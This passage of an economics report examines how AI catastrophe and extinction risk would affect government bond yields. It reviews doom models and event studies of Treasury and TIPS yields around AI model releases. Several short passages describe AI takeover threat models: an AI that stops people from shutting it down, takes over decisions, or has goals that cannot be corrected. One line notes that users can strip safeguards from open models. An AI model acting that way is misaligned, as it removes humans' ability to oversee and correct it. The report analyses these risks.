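The text contains another error that Chen doesn't list. It says that the larger singularity makes an extra unit of consumption 160,000 times as valuable to the household, but the right figure is 16 once the economy's tenfold growth is included. None of these errors affects the bond calculation, which depends only on the household's consumption after a singularity and the fact that bonds are worthless after extinction. The paper's formula for other companies' shares also reproduces the prices in its table.

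### One gamble or a lasting danger

Economists who study how much AI risk to accept usually model the catastrophe as extinction. In a 2024 paper, Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. In his 2025 paper, the one-time risk is 1% in the main case and comes after ten years. He says the cause could be a person who uses AI to design a deadly virus or a superintelligent AI that humans cannot control. He models both the same way, although a virus seems much more likely to leave survivors.

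Jones uses Covid-19 to judge how much people would pay to avoid extinction. He points out that Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% from the pandemic and gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. The comparison works because, for a selfish person, dying in a pandemic is as bad as dying along with everyone else. But the two risks move interest rates in opposite directions. If another such pandemic killed 0.3% of the population and cut consumption by 4%, each percentage point of its yearly probability would lower the safe rate by 0.08 points at γ = 2 and 0.17 points at γ = 4. By contrast, each percentage point of extinction hazard raises the safe rate by one point.

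A one-time risk also has little effect on long yields. Bonds that mature before the end of Jones's ten-year period do not change in price. Bonds that mature after it lose 1% of their value, which adds 0.1 percentage points to a ten-year yield but only 0.03 to a thirty-year yield.

Growiec and Prettner let the danger continue after AI takes control. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the risk into four steps: AI surpasses humans at all economically valuable work (with probability p₁), it takes over important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or they fit at first but cannot be corrected when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of doom is then

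p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%. Two-thirds of that chance comes from AI with the wrong goals from the start, and the rest from AI that goes wrong later.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways AI could cause human extinction. An AI might not care about humans, or it might provide most of what people want but leave out something they need to survive, such as fresh water. It might supply something lethal because its goals wrongly define that thing as good for people. Rapid growth might have side effects that slowly become deadly, or the AI might simply stop working after everyone depended on it. In some of these cases, people enjoy years of very fast growth before they die. Long-term yields would then be high mainly because of the growth, and the later danger would be hard to detect.

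"Doom" in this paper includes permanent disempowerment, but the calculations treat it as extinction. For bonds, that is right only if the AI also cancels existing debts. The fifth case might not be extinction either. Growiec and Prettner imagine survivors who fall back to primitive technology amid violent conflict. In that world, a store of food or tools would be very valuable, but a Treasury bond would probably be worthless. Fear of this outcome should raise bond yields even though people survive.

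### Is AI risk all or nothing?

An AI catastrophe might leave no survivors, because an AI that had taken over would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down. Growiec and Prettner expect that people could not win control back. Some tournament participants added that an AI might use up resources that people need, or cool the planet to suit its machines. An AI that made the Earth uninhabitable would not have to find the millions of people who live in remote places, and the difficulty of hunting them down is the most obvious objection to the claim that no one would survive.

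A survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, cited by Hadshar, fits this view. The estimated probability by 2100 was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it causing extinction. Taken literally, this means that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Fear of such an AI would raise the safe rate whatever the value of γ.

The argument that an AI catastrophe would leave survivors relies less on what a superintelligent AI would do. People can misuse weaker systems to make weapons or attack power grids, and most of those people want to survive. Accidents and wars also tend to stop well short of killing everyone. Some experts on the 2026 panel thought that smaller disasters would warn governments to impose protections before a disaster killed 10% of humanity. If they are right, the warnings would make both extinction and very large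 survivable catastrophes less likely.

The forecasts suggest that a catastrophe is more likely to leave survivors than to cause extinction, at least for catastrophes as a whole. The case for extinction is strong only for an AI that can defeat every human attempt to stop it, and most routes to a large disaster do not require such an AI. But fear of a catastrophe lowers yields only if bonds still pay enough afterwards. If a catastrophe kills 10% of people and survivors lose 30% of their consumption, then with γ = 4 a bond has to pay at least 27% of what it promised, and with γ = 2 at least 54%. A government might manage that after a pandemic, but after an AI takeover it might no longer control whether bondholders are paid.

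Forecasters also expect extinction to make up a larger share of catastrophe risk over time. In the tournament, it made up 1% of the superforecasters' catastrophe risk up to 2030 and 6% of the experts'. For 2050 to 2100, the differences between their medians imply shares of 25% and 27%. Investors with these beliefs would fear mostly survivable disasters in the next few years, and extinction would matter more for the yields on very long bonds. Most government bonds mature within thirty years, before much of the extinction risk in these forecasts arises.

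## Evidence from bond yields around AI model releases

Bond prices depend on what investors believe about AI, which may differ from what experts forecast. AI companies release new models every few weeks, and investors learn something from each release about how fast AI is improving. If they think AI could bring a boom, a depression or extinction, long-term yields should move in response. Economists test this with an event study, which compares prices before and after a set of dates. Government borrowing and other influences on yields don't follow the release schedule, so over many releases their effects should roughly average out.

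### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi study 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. They chose these four companies because their models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025. An earlier version of their study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024.

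The study tracks bond yields from 30 trading days before each AI model release to 30 trading days after it, about six weeks on each side. The window starts early because news of a model can leak. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Ordinary Treasury yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks afterward. TIPS yields fell too. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release.

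Many of the windows overlap, so a single day can fall shortly after one release and shortly before another. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. The regression assumes that every release affects yields in the same way, which they acknowledge is imperfect.

### Whether the falls could be chance

There are only thirty release dates, and many other things moved yields in these years, so Andrews and Farboodi use a permutation test to estimate how often falls this large would appear if releases had no effect. They replace the real dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and repeat the estimate 5,000 times. The test treats release dates as random within a year, which would be wrong if one company rushed out a model in response to another's.

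Their time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole yield series forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. Because it needs so much data after the last release, it leaves out the eight most recent release dates.

The paper also groups the releases by how a median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved around the time of each release. The forecast is for when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general skill with robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median date moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for 13.

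The table gives p-values, each the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect. Each p-value covers all maturities of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds together, because one of many maturities could look unusual by chance.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
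| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the 17 releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner, especially over the shorter window. Over that window, ten-year TIPS yields also tended to fall most when the forecast date moved earlier by the most, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the two changes. Over the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

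Leaving out any one release changes the result little, even GPT-4, which OpenAI released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Yields still fall when some sets of two or three of the 17 releases are left out, but the falls are no longer statistically significant. The falls at long maturities remain unusual when Andrews and Farboodi compare them with random dates drawn only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

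Yields fell after good news about AI progress but, oddly, did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the 13 bad-news ones. But that probability had already passed 95% by late 2023, so it can explain little about the 23 releases in 2024 and 2025.

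### Less extinction, less bliss or less growth

Chow and colleagues argued that yields should rise when investors expect transformative AI sooner. Yields fell instead. To see what change in beliefs this would imply, Andrews and Farboodi use a model with power utility in which AI changes the growth rate permanently after ten years. In the notation used here, and leaving out influences unrelated to AI, the forward rate for a period of n years that starts in ten years is

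**ρ + π + γg − ½γ²vn,**

where v is the variance of investors' beliefs about the lasting growth rate, which matters more over longer periods because errors in growth compound. In this formula π is the yearly chance of either extinction or "bliss", an economy so abundant that nobody needs more of anything. A bond payment would be worthless in both cases, so yields cannot distinguish between them.

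Andrews and Farboodi calculate forward rates from TIPS yields and compare how much these rates change around AI model releases with their average change over all dates. They then fit a straight line to the results for n from 1 to 10. A change in v would give the line a slope, while a change in π or g would shift it up or down. The slope is almost exactly zero, but the line is 0.098 percentage points below zero, which is lower than the line in about 99% of the random draws.

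If the fall came entirely from π, the average release lowered the yearly chance of extinction or bliss by 0.098 percentage points. If it came entirely from g, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.098/γ, or 0.049 percentage points a year at γ = 2. The fall could also have come from both, in any combination of contributions that adds up to 0.098 points.

Multiplied by thirty releases, these changes amount to a fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of extinction or bliss, or 1.47 points in growth. Andrews and Farboodi find such changes surprisingly large and take them as a reason to consider other models. For the chance of extinction or bliss to fall that much, investors in late 2022 must have put it at 2.93% a year or more, which is about 26% over a decade. They would then have lowered that estimate by most of its value during three years of rapid AI progress.

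However, the totals probably exaggerate how much beliefs changed. The 30 windows contain 60 daily changes each, or 1,800 in all, but the whole period has only about 800 trading days, so the totals count many days more than once. Investors may also come to expect yields to fall at releases. A week without a release is then mild news in the other direction and should raise yields a little, but the totals leave out that rise.

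Even for a single release, the estimate covers only the second decade after it. Forward rates for that decade could fall because investors expect a danger sooner, but this cannot be the main explanation, because it would raise the ten-year yield, and TIPS yields at ten years and shorter maturities also fell. For example, a one-time 5% risk of extinction expected in year 15 adds about half a percentage point to the forward rate for years 11 to 20 and nothing to the ten-year yield. If a release makes investors expect the same risk in year 8 instead, the forward rate falls by about half a point and the ten-year yield rises by about half a point.

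### The relative-price test

Extinction would make every asset worthless at once, and Andrews and Farboodi use this to test for it without having to know γ, b or expected growth. Let S be the chance that humanity survives until a certain date. An asset that pays Y on that date has the price

V(Y) = S × E[SDF × Y | survival] + (1 − S) × 0.

Dividing by the price of another asset, which pays Z on the same date, gives

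V(Y)/V(Z) = E[SDF × Y | survival] / E[SDF × Z | survival].

S cancels out of the ratio of the two bond prices. Suppose an ordinary twenty-year bond costs 0.38 and an inflation-linked one costs 0.61. If S falls by a tenth, the prices fall to 0.342 and 0.549, but their ratio stays at 0.62. The same argument applies to bliss.

For a Treasury bond and a TIPS that each make a single payment in h years, the price ratio is ((1 + y)/(1 + y′))^(−h), where y is the ordinary yield and y′ the TIPS yield. Andrews and Farboodi find that this ratio rose around the releases. It changed little at short maturities, but the rise was at least marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more. A lower chance of extinction or bliss therefore cannot be the only reason bond prices changed.

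The ratio mainly reflects expected inflation, so this test cannot show how much of the fall in real yields came from π. Suppose a release convinces investors that inflation will be 0.1 percentage points a year lower and that extinction is less likely. The lower inflation forecast would raise the twenty-year ratio by about 2%, but the reduced fear of extinction could still account for the entire fall in the TIPS yield.

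The evidence that the gap between ordinary and TIPS yields narrowed is weaker still for the 17 releases that account for most of the fall in yields. Around those releases, the narrowing was at least marginally significant only at the longest maturities. Around the other 13, after which forecasters expected general AI later, the gap narrowed at all maturities, although the yields themselves changed little.

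A change in extinction risk could also move the ratio by itself if extinction were more likely in futures with low inflation. Suppose AI has an even chance of taking off. By maturity, an ordinary bond has lost 20% of its real value if AI takes off and 50% if it doesn't, and a fifth of takeoffs have ended in extinction. If the SDF is otherwise the same in both futures, the ratio of the ordinary bond's price to the TIPS price is 0.633. If investors learn that takeoffs are safe, the ratio rises to 0.650 because the low-inflation future makes up more of the cases in which anyone survives, even though their inflation forecast for each future is unchanged.

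### A disaster hazard shifts the level

The flat slope does not rule out greater fear of a survivable disaster. A constant yearly risk of such a disaster lowers all forward rates by the same amount, so it shifts the level of the line just as a fall in π does.

Andrews and Farboodi's model puts such disasters in a remainder term, which includes everything that affects consumption growth except AI's lasting effect. They assume this term changes by the same amount around releases as at other times. The assumption fails if a release makes investors more afraid of a disaster.

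The next table shows how much beliefs would have to change per release to lower forward rates by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi do not calculate the last two rows, which are inferred from their estimate and the disaster term. The assumed disaster destroys 30% of consumption, but bonds still pay in full.

| Change in beliefs per release | γ = 2 (points) | γ = 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower yearly chance of extinction or bliss | −0.098 | −0.098 |
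| Lower expected growth | −0.049 | −0.025 |
| Higher yearly chance of a survivable disaster | +0.094 | +0.031 |
| The same, if the extinction hazard also rises by 0.05 points | +0.142 | +0.047 |

A rise in p of about 0.09 points at γ = 2, or 0.03 points at γ = 4, would therefore have the same effect on forward rates as the estimated fall in π. In the last row, each release raises investors' estimates of both extinction risk and survivable-disaster risk, and forward rates still fall because of the increase in the second. At γ = 4, they fall even though the two estimates rise by almost the same amount.

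A rise in p also fits the pattern of the forecasts better. Yields fell most when forecasters began to expect general AI sooner. Faster progress seems unlikely to reduce the chances of both extinction and bliss, but it could easily make people more afraid of losing their income or of an attack that uses AI.

But the price ratio limits what kind of disaster investors could have feared. Ordinary Treasury bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS, when they should have become cheaper if investors feared a disaster in which the government inflated away its debts. A slump with falling prices, like the Great Depression, would fit better.

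### What shares, company bonds and options would add

The equity premium could help distinguish less fear of extinction from more fear of a survivable disaster, because disaster risk raises the premium and extinction risk does not affect it. The predicted change in the premium also varies across models of AI. In Caleb Maresca's model, as described by Marginal Revolution, the premium rises from 6% to over 20% while the safe rate falls to near zero. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) fits a model to AI companies' investment and finds that the premium rises by about 3 percentage points and the safe rate by half a point.

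Nobody can observe the premium directly, because share prices also depend on expected profits. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, apart from brief movements early in the window. This is weak evidence against a fall in π, because a permanent fall of 0.098 percentage points would raise an index that sells for 20 times dividends by only about 2%, which would be hard to detect among the stock market's ordinary swings. Shares also pay dividends over many years, so the relative-price test would need an asset that pays only one year's dividends.

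The credit spread on company bonds is the extra yield they offer over government bonds of similar maturity. Fear of extinction should leave this spread unchanged, while fear of a survivable disaster should widen it because more companies would default. Around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, spreads narrowed slightly, but not significantly. This counts somewhat against a rise in p, the perceived probability of a survivable disaster.

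The expected widening is very small, however. If company bonds lost 20% more of their value than Treasuries in the disaster, the rises in p from the table would widen spreads by about 0.04 points at γ = 2 and 0.03 at γ = 4. News about AI also affects how likely AI companies are to repay their debts, which could hide such a change. Possibly for this reason, spreads widened significantly around the 13 releases that made forecasters expect general AI later.

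Options could provide a more direct test. A put option pays its owner if share prices fall below a set level by a set date. If that level is half of today's index, the option is close to insurance against a survivable disaster. When extinction risk, π, falls, the prices of this option and a Treasury bond maturing on the same date rise in the same proportion. When disaster risk, p, rises, the option becomes more expensive relative to the bond. Andrews and Farboodi use option prices only through the VIX, which covers just the next thirty days, to control for other news. Options that last ten years or more rarely trade on exchanges, so this test would work better for fears about the next few years.

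### Open and closed models

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning the company keeps private the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

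Yields moved in opposite directions around the two kinds of release. The table shows the change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, relative to the trend. Each range covers the values on different days late in the window.

| Thirty-year bond | Closed releases (points) | Open releases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 |
| TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 |

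With all 47 releases pooled, the effect on yields is close to zero. The difference between open and closed releases is more certain than the rise in yields around open ones, which is not statistically significant in some tests. TIPS yields moved less than ordinary bond yields because expected inflation also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones.

In both papers, yields fall around releases of closed models. Andrews and Farboodi also test a longer list that adds 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, most of them open. Yields still fall around the releases that brought forecasts forward, but the result is less statistically significant. The longer list leaves out many of the open models in Björkegren's sample.

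Björkegren's result makes it harder to attribute the falls in yields to the speed of AI progress alone. Forecasts of general AI moved similarly around open and closed releases, and neither a model's quality nor its distance from the best model of the time explains why yields moved differently. Björkegren also finds no clear difference in yield movements between releases that brought forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. Among closed releases, the estimates have the same sign as Andrews and Farboodi's but are extremely imprecise.

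If yields fell around closed releases because π fell, π must have risen around open ones. Some investors might think open releases raise π, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and its maker cannot recall it. Others might expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, which would raise growth and therefore yields. Björkegren suggests that open models may also encourage many more firms to borrow and invest in their own AI.

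Growing fear of survivable disasters does not fit Björkegren's results very well either. It should raise the VIX and lower yields at the same time. There is weak evidence that the VIX rose around open releases compared with closed ones, but yields also rose around open releases.

The investment firm PIMCO published another event study in July 2026, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) reprinted. It measures how the real forward rate for the five years starting five years ahead moved on 43 release days since January 2023, leaving out the days around them. That rate rose about one percentage point over the whole period but fell a total of about one point on the release days, so it rose about two points on all other days.

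A one-day window picks up less unrelated news than a window of several weeks, but it misses reactions to earlier leaks. PIMCO does not report a significance test. If the rate normally moves by about 0.06 percentage points a day, the total for 43 random days would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so chance would seldom produce a fall of one percentage point. The study supports Andrews and Farboodi's main finding, but it is not independent evidence because it covers many of the same releases.

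PIMCO also estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from the term premium. If the same share applied to Andrews and Farboodi's 0.098 points, only about 0.05 points per release would reflect lower expected short-term rates. The rest could still reflect fear of a disaster, because investors accept a smaller premium on long bonds if they expect those bonds to gain value in bad times.

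### Other explanations for falling yields

Yields can also fall while investors expect faster growth and no catastrophe. In Maresca's model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, so the buyers who set the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less even as the economy grows. Yields then fall slightly at all maturities. Fear of a survivable disaster lowers yields in much the same way, except that the expected loss falls on everyone instead of only on bond buyers.

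Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI moves income to rich owners of capital, who save more of it, and that this eventually lowers the interest rate. Andrews and Farboodi cite this as a possible explanation of their results. In Caballero's model, however, the rate first rises while companies invest heavily and is lower only after they have built up enough capital. That could explain a fall in distant forward rates, but not the fall in TIPS yields at short maturities.

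Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth would raise American tax revenue much more than government spending, making Treasury debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the debt's value. In this report's terms, good news about AI raises R, the share of promised payments that investors expect bonds to deliver.

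Andrews and Farboodi doubt this because the price of five-year insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases, although five-year Treasury yields fell. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that default risk changed. It matters less if investors mainly feared that the government would inflate away its debts, because the insurance does not cover inflation. But a lower risk of inflation would not explain why yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too.

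AI companies' own borrowing pushes yields up. By September 2026 long-term Treasury yields were at their highest in several years, and analysts named the large volume of AI-related bonds as one cause, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Companies sell these bonds over many months, so event studies that cover only a few weeks around each release would miss most of the effect.
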